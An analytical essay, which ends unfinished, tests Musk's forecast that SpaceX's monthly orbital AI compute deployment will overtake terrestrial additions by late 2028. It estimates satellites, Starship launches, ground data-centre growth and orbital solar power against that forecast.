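# The launch and power arithmetic of Musk's forecast that orbital AI compute will overtake terrestrial by late 2028

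## What Musk forecast and how to turn it into numbers

An orbital data centre is a satellite, or a group of them, that carries AI chips, runs them on solar power and sends the results to the ground. The idea appeals to AI companies because electricity connections and building permits are hard to get on Earth, while a satellite in the right orbit is in sunlight almost all the time. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, has the largest plans. It has asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million computing satellites, a constellation it calls Starmind. It plans to launch them on Starship, its large reusable rocket. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, has applied for up to 51,600. The hardware in orbit today is experimental. Google's first test satellite, launched on 1 October 2026, generates about as much power as a microwave oven uses.

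At the end of that month, according to TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?*, Musk posted on X that the computing capacity SpaceX sends to orbit in a month will probably pass terrestrial computing at about the end of 2028. *“太空AI时代”很快到来？* (2026), a longer account in Chinese from the financial portal Eastmoney (东方财富网), adds his forecast that in 2029 the orbital figure will exceed the ground figure by a wide margin. Both accounts report Musk's English secondhand, so no argument should depend on the exact wording of either.

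Chinese outlets date the post to 31 October. *全球首富马斯克预言：2029年太空AI算力将远超地面算力* (2026), from the technology site ITHome (IT之家), went online at 15:37 Beijing time and dates the post to the same day. That was 2:37 a.m. in Texas, where SpaceX has its headquarters, so Musk posted on either 30 October or early on 31 October, Texas time.

Musk was replying to Shaun Maguire, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, which owns a large stake in SpaceX. Maguire had published a financial model in which SpaceX's revenue rises from $51.5 billion in 2026 to $274 billion in 2027 and $731 billion in 2028. In the model, SpaceX's computing capacity on the ground grows from 1 gigawatt at the start of 2026 to 21 gigawatts at the end of 2028, and each gigawatt earns about $40 billion a year. Maguire warned that politics and supply chains made these projections quite uncertain, and Musk thought they might be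 too low.

The forecast therefore comes from a conversation between two people with a stake in the company's growth. SpaceX was more guarded in its stock market filing. TechRadar notes that the company warned of "significant technical complexity and unproven technologies" and said orbital data centres might never become commercially viable. Google's head of data centre energy has put their cost at up to 100 times that of ground sites, according to The Information's *Google Energy Chief*.

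### Musk's earlier forecasts

Musk had been making forecasts of this kind for a year. Amuse on X's *Earth Orbit Is the Next Data Center*, an opinion newsletter, traces one to a post of 2 November 2025, in which Musk floated about 100 gigawatts a year of orbital capacity within four to five years, and a thousand times that later on, from factories on the Moon. The design figure that went with the 100 gigawatts was 100 kilowatts of computing per ton of satellite, which makes the target equal to a million tons a year. (SpaceX now states 70 kilowatts per ton for AI1, the first Starmind design.)

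In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Musk said that space would be "the most economically compelling place to put AI" in 36 months, "but probably closer to 30", as quoted in TechCrunch's *Elon Musk is getting serious about orbital data centers*. That puts the date between August 2028 and February 2029. Forethought's feasibility study, *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), quotes a similar claim with a looser date, "within two years, maybe three".

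In the same interview, Musk made a much bolder claim about quantity, according to Slashdot's *Musk Predicts SpaceX Will Launch More AI Compute Per Year*. He expected that within five years SpaceX would launch at least a few hundred gigawatts of AI capacity a year, more than the cumulative total on Earth. Patel reckoned that 100 gigawatts would take about 10,000 Starship launches. That agrees with the earlier arithmetic, since a million tons over 10,000 flights is 100 tons a flight. That many launches a year means one every 53 minutes. SpaceX's record at the time was 165 orbital launches in a year (Fortune, 2026). Musk thought 20 to 30 Starships could handle the 10,000 launches, which would mean each flying about once a day.

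In its prospectus, the document it published for investors before listing its shares, SpaceX kept the figure of 100 gigawatts a year but made it a long-term goal. New Space Economy (2026), a trade publication, reports that the company expected to start deploying AI satellites "as early as 2028" and to need thousands of launches a year to reach the goal.

Then in June 2026 Musk gave a schedule, and it is the most useful of the earlier statements because it has a number for each year. SpaceX would reach an annual rate of 1 gigawatt by the end of 2027, 10 gigawatts a year later, and perhaps 100 gigawatts a year after that. Dividing by twelve puts the schedule in the monthly terms of the October post:

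| By the end of | Annual rate | Deployment rate per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 GW | 0.08 GW |
| 2028 | 10 GW | 0.83 GW |
| 2029 | perhaps 100 GW | 8.3 GW |

The Decoder's *SpaceX wants to put data centers in orbit* reports a matching target of mass-producing the satellites by the end of 2027.

In August Musk said the first launch would come in the fourth quarter of 2027 and promised significant scale in 2028. In a further post on 14 August, he wrote that orbital computing would be "the only way to scale AI probably sometime in 2029" because of power shortages and permitting trouble on land. Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Hit Earth's Power Wall in 2029* (2026) quotes the post.

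The start date has moved up over the year, from 2028 in the prospectus to late 2027. By 1 October, Griessel (2026) was telling general readers in *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* that satellite computing might arrive by 2027. Even so, a first launch in the fourth quarter of 2027 would leave SpaceX only twelve to fourteen months to overtake terrestrial compute by the end of 2028.

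### Monthly additions and the installed total

The October forecast is about the deployment rate, meaning the computing capacity added each month, rather than the installed total, meaning all the capacity operating at a given time. Orbit can overtake the ground on deployment rate years before it does on installed total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ground has 50 gigawatts and gains 1 gigawatt a month, while orbit starts from nothing and gains 2 gigawatts a month. Orbit leads on deployment rate from the first month, but it closes the gap in installed total by only 1 gigawatt a month, so it needs more than four years to draw level.

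Press coverage has blurred the two. According to the IT之家 headline, AI computing in space will far exceed computing on the ground in 2029. Most readers would take this to mean totals, although the article correctly describes monthly additions.

Both accounts also compare a month of orbital deployment with "terrestrial compute" without saying that the ground figure is monthly too. The sensible reading compares a month's additions in orbit with a month's additions on the ground. The literal reading would require SpaceX to launch as much capacity in one month as the whole Earth has. Musk can hardly have meant that, because his boldest claim in February allowed five years before a whole year of launches would match the total on Earth.

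Musk made two claims about rates. The first, for the end of 2028, holds if the orbital rate is ahead of the terrestrial rate by any margin, and Musk hedged it with "probably" and "around". The second, for 2029, is stronger but gives no number. If the June schedule is a guide, Musk had in mind a further tenfold rise in the orbital rate during that year. Neither claim implies that most of the world's AI will be running in space by 2029.

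Orbital additions of AI compute could overtake ground additions either because orbital additions rise or because ground additions fall. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, has modelled what it calls the Elon Musk scenario, in which ground additions peak in 2028 and then stay low for decades while chip production keeps growing. Musk's August post suggests a similar outcome. A slump in ground construction would reduce the number of satellites needed for the forecast to come true, but many would still be needed.

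### Which ground capacity, and when capacity counts

"Terrestrial" could mean every AI data centre in the world or only SpaceX's own. The context supports the narrow reading, since the ground capacity in Maguire's model is SpaceX's and TechRadar describes the orbital side as what SpaceX deploys. However, neither account qualifies "terrestrial", and the August post was about AI as a whole. The wide reading is more natural for a public forecast, and the press read it that way, but the narrow one is plausible enough that the arithmetic has to cover both.

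On the narrow reading, which counts only SpaceX's own additions on land, the October forecast requires little more than Musk had already scheduled in June. On SpaceX's earnings call of 20 October, Musk said the company could add about 10 gigawatts on land in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Could Add About 10 Gigawatts of Ground AI Capacity* (2026). That is 0.83 gigawatts a month, the same as the orbital rate in the June schedule for the end of 2028. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) put the target from the same call at 13 gigawatts or more in total by the end of 2027. If SpaceX then followed Maguire's model to 21 gigawatts, it would add about 8 gigawatts during 2028, or 0.67 a month. The wide reading requires more because it also counts everyone else's additions, and if it is right, Musk may have raised the June schedule without announcing it.

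SpaceX could also make the narrow reading true by deciding to stop building on land, because even a modest satellite programme would then add more capacity than the company adds on the ground. JPMorgan analysts quoted by Benzinga expect it to stop at roughly 9 gigawatts on the ground in 2029 and put later additions in orbit.

Musk also didn't specify when capacity starts to count. After launch, a satellite still has to reach its orbit, unfold its solar arrays and pass its tests, and some satellites fail. The delay would hardly matter if SpaceX launched the same capacity every month, but it matters a lot when launches are growing quickly. On the June schedule, the capacity launched per month grows tenfold in a year, or about 21% a month. If satellites took three months to enter service, the capacity starting work in a given month would be only 56% of the capacity launched that month. SpaceX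 could therefore overtake terrestrial compute in capacity launched while still being well behind in capacity that is working.

Developers may likewise count a ground site when they announce it, when the chips arrive or when the power comes on. A fair comparison counts orbital and ground capacity at the same stage, and working capacity is the better choice because that is what customers can use. Installed capacity can be much higher than working capacity. Google's test satellite, for example, carries four AI chips, but its solar panels can run only one at a time, for about 20 minutes a session.

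### Kilowatts, gigawatts and chips

A kilowatt is 1,000 watts. A gigawatt is a million kilowatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Both are rates of energy use, so a 1-gigawatt data centre draws 1 gigawatt the whole time it runs at full load, and "1 gigawatt a month" means adding enough machines each month to draw another gigawatt.

The industry measures AI capacity by electrical power partly because chips change with each generation, so chip counts from 2024 and 2028 aren't comparable. Electricity is also hard for developers on the ground to get, and in orbit the amount needed determines the size of the solar array and of the radiators that shed the heat.

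Power can be converted to chips only roughly, because the rate depends on where the power is measured. In the February interview, Musk put it at about 1 gigawatt of generation for 330,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or 3.0 kilowatts each, including networking, storage, cooling on the hottest day of the year and spare generating capacity. The Decoder equates the 150 kilowatts of SpaceX's first AI satellite with roughly one rack of the same chips. A rack holds 72, which gives 2.1 kilowatts each. This lower figure is close to IT power, the electricity used by the computing equipment itself. Musk's is nearer to facility power, the draw of a whole ground data centre, plus a reserve. By these numbers, a gigawatt of satellite payload supports about 45% more chips than a gigawatt of generation on the ground, so comparing the two without converting understates orbital compute relative to terrestrial.

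A gigawatt in orbit may suit fewer kinds of work than one on the ground. The Decoder points out that chips on separate satellites lack the tight connections that complex AI training needs. The comparison here still uses power because Musk's forecast concerns capacity.

### The three formulas

Three divisions turn any deployment rate into hardware and launches:

- **satellites** = capacity ÷ power per satellite
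- **tonnes** = capacity ÷ specific power
- **flights** = tonnes ÷ payload per flight

Capacity is the amount to deploy in a month, in kilowatts (a gigawatt is a million kilowatts). Power per satellite, also in kilowatts, is 150 at peak and 120 on average for AI1. Using the average raises the number of satellites needed for the same capacity by 25%. Specific power is kilowatts of computing per tonne of complete satellite, including the solar arrays, radiators and structure. Payload per flight is the tonnes of satellites that one Starship delivers to the intended orbit, which may be less than its advertised payload to a lower orbit. In the formulas, SpaceX's "ton" is a metric tonne. If the company meant the US short ton of 907 kilograms, the specific power would be about a tenth higher.

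The number of launches doesn't depend on whether SpaceX builds many small satellites or fewer large ones, unless they are so bulky that they fill Starship before reaching its weight limit. Combining the second and third formulas gives flights = capacity ÷ (specific power × payload per flight), so doubling either specific power or payload per flight halves the launches. The number of satellites does affect manufacturing and licensing.

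These formulas give capacity at launch. For a working-capacity target, their input is the target divided by the share of satellites that enter service. If 5% fail, 1 gigawatt of working capacity requires launching about 1.05 gigawatts.

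## How many gigawatts are being added on the ground

In 2026, companies are adding roughly 2 gigawatts of AI computing capacity a month on the ground, and by late 2028 they will probably be adding closer to 4. Both numbers are estimates, because nobody publishes a monthly count. The published figures cover announced projects, buildings under construction, chips sold or electricity used, and some include the power of a whole site while others include only that of its computers. Estimating the monthly rate of ground deployment that orbit must exceed requires converting them all to one measure.

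### From facility power to IT power

A data center's power usage effectiveness (PUE) is its total power divided by the power its IT equipment uses. The rest goes to cooling, lighting and electrical losses. A site with a PUE of 1.3 needs 1.3 gigawatts of supply for every gigawatt its IT equipment uses.

The research group Epoch AI estimates the ratio at peak load, because a site needs enough supply for its busiest hour. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes about 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for most others. The calculations here use 1.3, and using 1.2 or 1.4 instead changes a result by 7 or 8%.

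The conversion from a yearly facility figure to a monthly IT figure is then:

**monthly IT power** = yearly facility power ÷ 12 ÷ 1.3

For example, adding 12 gigawatts of facility power a year means adding 1 gigawatt a month, of which 0.77 gigawatts is IT power. The thresholds use IT power because the 150-kilowatt figure for SpaceX's AI1 satellite also covers only the computing payload.

### AI data centres worldwide

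Chip sales are a better starting point for a world total than a list of known sites, since every AI data centre needs chips whether or not its owner has announced it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the 86 sites in its database have 44% of the world's AI computing.

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by major manufacturers as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts of facility power. It multiplied the number of each type of chip sold by its rated power, and then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other infrastructure. Some of those chips may not have been installed yet. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* (2026) reports almost the same total, 29.6 gigawatts, from Stanford University's AI Index. Dividing 30 by 1.3 gives 23 gigawatts of IT power.

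We can estimate how much of that arrived in 2025 from the growth rate of power. In the Stanford figures, AI computing capacity grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, but power grows more slowly because newer chips do more computing per watt. In Epoch AI's data, the record for computing capacity at a single site has also grown by a factor of 3.3 a year (doubling every seven months), while the record for power has grown by a factor of 2.3 (doubling every ten months). If worldwide power also grew by a factor of 2.3, it was 13 gigawatts at the end of 2024, and 17 gigawatts were added during 2025. That is 1.4 gigawatts a month of facility power, or 1.1 of IT power.

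There are three ways to carry this forward to 2026:

- **Spending growth.** Arnold (2026), in *AI data center build advances at full speed*, puts capital spending by the 14 largest listed data centre operators at close to $750 billion in 2026, against a little under $450 billion in 2025. If additions rose in proportion, they are now 1.8 gigawatts a month.
- **The power trend.** If additions kept growing 2.3 times a year, they are 2.5 gigawatts a month.
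- **Cost per gigawatt.** SemiAnalysis uses $50 billion a gigawatt in Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026), in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, while Cape Fear Advisors cite a figure equal to about $30 billion for the cloud company CoreWeave. At those prices $750 billion buys 15 to 25 gigawatts, or 1.3 to 2.1 a month. Some of the money goes on other things, but the total also leaves out private companies.

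A round 2 gigawatts a month fits all three reasonably well.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects much less growth, with AI-focused data centres using about 465 terawatt-hours in 2030, according to Tech Jack Solutions. That equals an average draw of 53 gigawatts. If the sites run at two-thirds of capacity on average, they need 80 gigawatts of facility power. Growing from 30 to 80 gigawatts in five years requires adding only 0.8 gigawatts a month, or 0.6 of IT power. SpaceX alone plans to add more than that in 2027, so either the projection is too low or many current plans will fail.

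Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 2024 report also estimates electricity use. Mytton (2026), in *AI data center energy in 2026*, calls it the best technical baseline for US demand. The laboratory bases its estimate on equipment shipments and assumptions about PUE and how heavily the machines run, and the IEA extended the same method to the world. The laboratory's estimate covers only the United States and predates most of the current build, so it can't set a worldwide threshold for 2026.

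### All data centres

The widest threshold also includes the data centres that run websites, storage and business software. An investor memo from Galileo Research (2026) cites the property firm JLL's worldwide total of 103 gigawatts. Electricity use in 2025 grew by 17% for all data centres and 50% for AI-focused ones, according to IEA figures also reported by Tech Jack Solutions.

Those rates imply that total capacity was 88 gigawatts a year earlier, of which AI accounted for 20. Everything else therefore grew from 68 to 73 gigawatts over the year, or about 0.4 a month. This estimate is rough because it applies growth in electricity use to capacity. The IEA's 50% is also far below the growth in chip sales, since a chip sold in November uses little electricity that year. But conventional data centres would have to grow several times faster to change the result much. Adding 0.4 to the AI figure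 gives 2.4 gigawatts a month for all data centres in 2026.

Construction figures suggest a lower rate. Arnold counts over 23 gigawatts of data centre capacity under construction worldwide at the end of September 2025, which would add 1.0 to 1.3 gigawatts a month if the projects take 18 to 24 months to finish. The count is more than a year old and leaves out projects that started later and finished quickly. It may also miss chips installed in existing buildings, as at SpaceX's first two Colossus sites. Even so, the gap is a reason to suspect that 2.4 gigawatts a month is too high.

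Announced capacity is far larger, but it is a much less useful guide to what is being built. BloombergNEF's *Six things to know about BNEF's new US data center capacity outlook* reports that the announced US pipeline has grown by 101 gigawatts since December 2025. At the global rate of 2.4 gigawatts a month, building that increase alone would take three and a half years.

### SpaceX's own sites

SpaceX publishes what it calls nameplate compute. According to Cape Fear Advisors, this is the number of GPUs (AI chips) installed at the end of a quarter multiplied by their all-in power draw, excluding cooling and power losses. The figure therefore needs no conversion to IT power.

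On its 4 August earnings call, SpaceX (2026) reported 1.4 gigawatts at mid-2026, up from 0.4 a year earlier, and expected to pass 2 gigawatts by the end of the year. Musk said computing capacity would be closer to 10 gigawatts than to 5 by the end of 2027. SpaceX also had a "tentative target" of 20 gigawatts of power and cooling by then, but Musk didn't expect to reach it and thought 15 more likely if a quarter of the projects ran late. SpaceX deliberately plans more power and cooling than computing capacity because chips cost much more than the equipment around them, and it doesn't want chips sitting idle for lack of power.

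On the October call, Musk raised the computing figure to 13 gigawatts or more. 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the call, gives 10 gigawatts of additions in 2027, on top of 2.5 to 3 at the end of 2026. The plan was now to add 20 gigawatts of power and cooling in 2027. At a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, 13 gigawatts of computing needs 16 to 18 gigawatts of supply, so the 15 gigawatts Musk had forecast in August would not have been enough.

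| Period | Nameplate compute at the end | Added per month |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2026 | 1.4 GW | 0.13 GW |
| July to September 2026 | 1.7 GW | 0.10 GW |
| October to December 2026, forecast | 2.5 to 3 GW | 0.27 to 0.43 GW |
| 2027, forecast | about 13 GW | 0.83 GW |

If SpaceX meets its year-end forecast, it will have added an average of about 0.2 gigawatts a month from April to December. Its planned rate for 2027 is eight times its third-quarter rate. SpaceX plans to add more in one year than the 9.1-gigawatt total of the five largest data centres in Epoch AI's ranking by planned final size, which include its own Colossus 2.

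Musk's chip numbers alone don't add up to 0.83 gigawatts a month. He expected to install about 200,000 GB300 chips a month for the rest of 2026 and to keep up that pace in 2027. At the 1.4 to 2.0 kilowatts per chip that Cape Fear Advisors assume, that is 0.28 to 0.40 gigawatts a month. Each chip would have to draw 4.2 kilowatts to reach 0.83 gigawatts. SpaceX will mostly install Nvidia's newer Rubin chips in 2027, but it will probably also need many more of them.

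Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis nevertheless wrote in August that SpaceX was on track for about 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027. One reason is how quickly its power plant at Southaven, Mississippi, has grown, from 27 gas turbines (about 495 megawatts) in February 2026 to 69 (over 1.2 gigawatts) in July. That is 0.14 gigawatts a month. However, adding 10 gigawatts of computing in a year requires about 1.1 gigawatts of new facility power a month, nearly eight times as much. SemiAnalysis accepts that SpaceX will have to search the whole country for land with gas and easy permits.

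For 2028, the path in Shaun Maguire's financial model gives 0.67 gigawatts a month. Analysts' spending forecasts imply a similar or lower figure. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports that analysts expect $197.4 billion of capital spending in fiscal 2028. Subtracting $22.8 billion for the Starlink side of the business leaves $174.6 billion. At Cape Fear Advisors' range of $22.5 to $34.5 billion a gigawatt, that would buy 5 to 8 gigawatts, or 0.4 to 0.65 a month, but some of the money will go to Starship and satellites instead. These forecasts predate the October call. At the same cost per gigawatt, adding 10 gigawatts in 2027 would take at least $225 billion, more than the total capital spending analysts expected from SpaceX in fiscal 2028.

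### The three thresholds in late 2028

A projection for worldwide AI data centres has to cover the two and a half years from mid-2026 to the end of 2028, long enough for small differences in growth to matter a lot.

The low case comes from BloombergNEF's scenario based on AI chip sales, in which up to 325 gigawatts are added worldwide between 2023 and 2033. That averages 2.5 to 2.7 gigawatts a month, or about 2 gigawatts of IT power. If additions rise steadily, the rate in 2028, the middle of the period, would be close to this average, so additions would hardly grow from their present level. BloombergNEF presents the scenario as an upper bound, but the estimates for 2026 already reach that rate.

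The high case assumes that additions keep growing at 67% a year, the rate at which the big operators raised their spending in 2026. Monthly additions would then rise from 2 gigawatts to 7, costing $2.5 to $4.2 trillion a year at $30 to $50 billion a gigawatt. If power instead continued its 2.3-fold yearly growth, additions would reach 16 gigawatts a month and cost $6 to $10 trillion a year, which is too much to take seriously as a forecast.

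The central case of 4 gigawatts a month assumes that additions double, growing 32% a year. Building at that rate would cost $1.4 to $2.4 trillion a year. Projects already under way partly support this case. Four of the five largest planned sites in Epoch AI's ranking are due for completion in 2028. By August 2026, Microsoft had also signed contracts for 10 gigawatts, which Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect to contribute capacity in late 2027 and 2028.

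Each case for all data centres adds 0.5 gigawatts a month of conventional capacity. The SpaceX row uses the analysts' spending forecast as its low case, Maguire's model as its central case and a continuation of Musk's 2027 pace as its high case.

| Threshold, GW of IT power per month | 2026 | Late 2028, low | Late 2028, central | Late 2028, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's own ground additions | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
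| AI data centres worldwide | 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| All data centres worldwide | 2.4 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 |

Under Musk's June schedule, orbital capacity would grow by 0.83 gigawatts a month, about a fifth of the central estimate for AI data centres worldwide.

### Why a fast ground build raises the bar

Every extra 10 gigawatts a year added on land raises the threshold by 0.83 gigawatts a month, which would take about 5,600 more AI1 satellites a month to match at peak power. SpaceX's own additions on land, including those in Memphis, count as terrestrial on all three readings, so they also increase the number of satellites it has to launch.

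For the same reason, delay makes the threshold harder to reach. In the central case, the threshold for AI data centres rises from 4 gigawatts a month in late 2028 to 5.3 a month in late 2029, so an orbital programme that slips by twelve months has to reach a rate about a third higher.

A fast ground build also weakens the case for orbit, since a company that can power 10 gigawatts of new computing in a year has found a way around the shortage of power and permits on land. Both kinds of data centre draw on the same supply of chips, so chips installed on the ground aren't available to launch.

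### Will power and permits stop ground growth?

Musk's reply, in the August post that Benzinga quoted, is that the ground build will probably hit a wall in 2029. Even if he is right, that would be too late to help his forecast for the end of 2028. It matters more for his second claim, that orbit will be far ahead in 2029. But the threshold orbit has to pass will fall only if ground additions shrink, not if they merely stop growing.

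There is good evidence that power is a serious constraint. Forethought describe queues for grid connections and manufacturing backlogs for gas turbines, both several years long. Galileo Research put the wait for transformers at more than 160 weeks. At that rate, a transformer ordered in December 2026 would arrive at the end of 2029, and one needed for a site opening in late 2028 had to be ordered by late 2025. Tech Jack Solutions cite the research firm Sightline Climate, which counted 11 gigawatts of capacity that companies had announced but not started building, and blame the grid for the delay. The stalled capacity equals only about five months of worldwide additions at the 2026 rate.

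Developers have responded by generating their own power, mostly from gas. Satellite tracking for the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* found that many of these projects were still at an early stage. AI servers are also hard for a small power plant to supply because their demand repeatedly swings by more than half of rated capacity within a second, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Other customers help absorb such swings on a large grid, but an isolated site needs batteries or other equipment.

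Still, these problems can delay construction and raise its cost, but neither prevents it. Forethought argue that turbine makers can expand and that developers can combine gas, solar and batteries away from the grid. They estimate that building and running 1 gigawatt for five years costs $37.6 billion with a grid connection, $36.8 billion with on-site solar and gas, and $42.5 billion off the grid with enough batteries to run without backup. The most expensive option costs only 13% more than the grid connection because computing hardware makes up $25.6 billion of each total. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that scarce capacity available at short notice rents for up to $50 billion a gigawatt per year. A developer who can charge close to that will pay an extra $5 billion over five years to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

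The estimates show that off-grid power is affordable, but they don't prove that factories can supply enough equipment for 4 or 5 gigawatts a month. SpaceX provides the best evidence on supply. SemiAnalysis tracks the equipment available from more than 30 makers of turbines, engines and fuel cells, and it sees enough options for SpaceX to expand substantially in 2027. Musk also assumes that the equipment exists in his plan to add 20 gigawatts of power and cooling that year. The supply is unlikely to run out within two years, particularly while manufacturers have good reason to expand.

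Musk has also been inconsistent about which shortage matters most. In August he told investors that the limiting factor was memory chips, with output growing about 20% a year. In October he said power, cooling and infrastructure were more limiting than chips. A memory shortage would hold back satellites as much as ground sites.

Permits are harder to forecast because they depend on politics. A local ban can stop a project, but the developer can often move it. SpaceX put a power plant for its Memphis site a kilometre away, across the state border, to avoid a permitting delay. Local bans could stop growth only if they covered most of the places with suitable land and gas.

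If a nationwide halt cut American additions to zero, the central threshold for late 2028 would fall from 4 gigawatts a month to about 1, because about three-quarters of the capacity that Arnold counted under construction was in the United States. But large AI data centres take up to two years to build, so to have that effect by the end of 2028, a halt would have to begin around the start of 2027 or stop projects already under construction.

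## How much electricity a satellite gets from sunlight

The central estimate is that AI data centres on the ground will add 4 gigawatts a month in late 2028. At SpaceX's figure of 250 watts per square metre of solar array, matching that in orbit would take about 16 square kilometres of new array every month. The actual area depends on how much of the sunlight reaches the chips as electricity and how much time the satellites spend in Earth's shadow.

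### From sunlight to chips

Above the atmosphere, sunlight carries about 1,361 watts per square metre. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, works out how large an array a satellite needs to deliver 1 megawatt of IT power until the end of its life. Turyshev, who works at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, arrives at 5,640 square metres. His assumptions imply these losses for each square metre:

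| Step | Share kept | Watts left |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight arriving | | 1,361 |
| Cell efficiency, gaps between cells, heat and aim | 22% | 300 |
| Ageing under radiation | 85% | 255 |
| Conversion and distribution | 92% | 235 |
| Recharging batteries after eclipses | 94% | 222 |
| The satellite's own systems | 80% | 177 |

The chips get 13% of the sunlight. Several losses occur when the array turns sunlight into electricity. A cell with 25% efficiency would supply 300 watts per square metre if gaps, heat and imperfect aim reduced its output by another 12%. Cells produce less when they are hot, and an array in constant sunlight has no night in which to cool. Bargatin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers*, calculate a steady 90°C for a thin plastic-backed panel. The satellite's coolant pumps, thrusters, pointing and communications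 also use some of the electricity. Ageing reduces output too, by an amount that is hard to predict. Turyshev gives a range of 75 to 95% for the output that remains at the end of life.

SpaceX's figure of 250 watts is 18% of the arriving sunlight. It is unclear whether this figure is for a new or an aged array. It is close to the 255 watts that Turyshev's array produces after ageing, so it may already include that loss.

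### The dawn-dusk orbit and its eclipses

A satellite in an ordinary low orbit passes through Earth's shadow for up to about 35 minutes per orbit. A dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit avoids most of this by following the line between day and night. The pull of Earth's equatorial bulge slowly rotates the plane of an orbit. At the right tilt, about 98° for the altitudes SpaceX has in mind, the plane rotates exactly once a year, which keeps it facing the Sun.

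It faces only the Sun's average position, though. The Sun moves 23° north and south over the year, and the orbit itself leans about 8° past the poles. Around one solstice the two angles add up, and the satellite dips into shadow on every lap for weeks. Cooper and Nikas (2026), in *Eclipse-minimising sun-synchronous orbits in a mean-Sun rotating frame*, calculate how long this lasts at each height:

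| Altitude | Days a year with eclipses | Longest eclipse | Share of the year in shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 km | 102 | 22.7 min | 5.4% |
| 600 km | 92 | 20.7 min | 4.3% |
| 800 km | 74 | 16.9 min | 2.7% |
| 1,000 km | 56 | 13.0 min | 1.5% |
| 1,200 km | 36 | 8.7 min | 0.6% |
| 1,400 km and above | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Their formula also matches the published eclipse seasons of three solar observatories to within a few days.

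Musk said in a June video with Ian Dahl of SpaceX's Starlink team that he expects AI1 to fly at 600 to 800 kilometres (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). Flying above 1,400 kilometres would give the satellites only 3 to 4% more sunlight and take them into the inner radiation belt. Bargatin and colleagues choose 1,600 kilometres to avoid eclipses, and estimate a radiation dose there of about 1,000 rad a year behind 20 millimetres of water and aluminium. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, which describes Google's plans, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) estimate about 150 rad a year for their lower orbit, behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimetres of aluminium.

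SpaceX's application to the Federal Communications Commission also covers orbits tilted only 30° from the equator. These are easier to reach, but Cooper and Nikas calculate that a satellite in such an orbit at 500 kilometres spends 36% of its time in Earth's shadow. If the satellites had no batteries, SpaceX would need 56% more of them in this orbit than in constant sunlight to do the same work in a year.

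### Batteries or a pause

During an eclipse, a satellite can slow its chips down or run them from a battery, which adds considerable weight. Suppose AI1 draws 120 kilowatts for its chips and another 30 for everything else. It would then use 52 kilowatt-hours during a 20.7-minute eclipse. Turyshev assumes that only 64% of a battery's original capacity is usable by the end of its life, so the satellite would need a battery with an original capacity of about 81 kilowatt-hours. At 150 to 265 watt-hours per kilogram, that battery would weigh 300 to 540 kilograms, or 14 to 25% of the roughly 2.1 tonnes that SpaceX's figures imply for the whole satellite.

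The array would also be too small. It has to recharge the battery while running the chips, and at 600 kilometres it gets only 76 minutes of sunlight per orbit in the worst weeks. AI1's array produces 150 kilowatts, but keeping the chips at 120 kilowatts throughout each orbit would take 156, assuming 10% battery losses, plus power for the satellite's own systems.

Pausing the chips during eclipses loses only 2.7 to 4.3% of a year's computing at the planned heights, so it is the better choice for any work that can wait or move to another satellite. SpaceX would still need a small battery to keep the rest of the satellite running. The loss is seasonal, and in the worst weeks each satellite is dark for up to a fifth of every orbit. SpaceX could even this out by having some satellites cross the equator northbound at 6 a.m. local time, which puts their eclipses around December, and others at 6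 p.m., which puts them around June.

### Does orbit yield five times as much?

SpaceX's stock market filing claims that arrays in space can generate "more than five times the energy per unit area" of arrays on the ground (quoted in The Panic Attack's *The Stack Elon Doesn't Own*). Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate up to eight times as much as at a mid-latitude site, and Forethought estimates three to five times as much as at a good site on the ground.

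Most of the difference comes from the choice of ground site. Manufacturers rate ground panels in sunlight of 1,000 watts per square metre. A panel's capacity factor is its average output, nights and clouds included, as a share of that rating. In orbit the sunlight is 1,361 watts for about 96% of the year, an average of 1,310, which gives:

**orbit-to-ground ratio** = 1.31 ÷ capacity factor

A solar panel in orbit produces about eight times as much electricity as the same panel at a cloudy mid-latitude site, where a typical capacity factor is 16%. The ratio falls to about five at a sunny site with a capacity factor of 26%, and to about four at the best desert plants, where panels turn to follow the Sun and capacity factors reach about 33%.

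The comparison of sunlight assumes that panels work equally well in both places. At SpaceX's own figure for AI1 of 250 watts per square metre, an array generating for 96% of the year would produce about 2,100 kilowatt-hours per square metre. A ground panel with 22% efficiency produces about 500 at the sunny site and 640 at the best desert plants. The satellite would therefore produce 4.2 or 3.3 times as much electricity per square metre, so SpaceX's claim is reasonable for sunlight but too high for the electricity its own satellite would produce.

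The ratio also matters less than it seems, because a ground developer can make up for weak sunlight with more panels. Supplying power at night is harder and takes batteries or gas.

### The array on AI1

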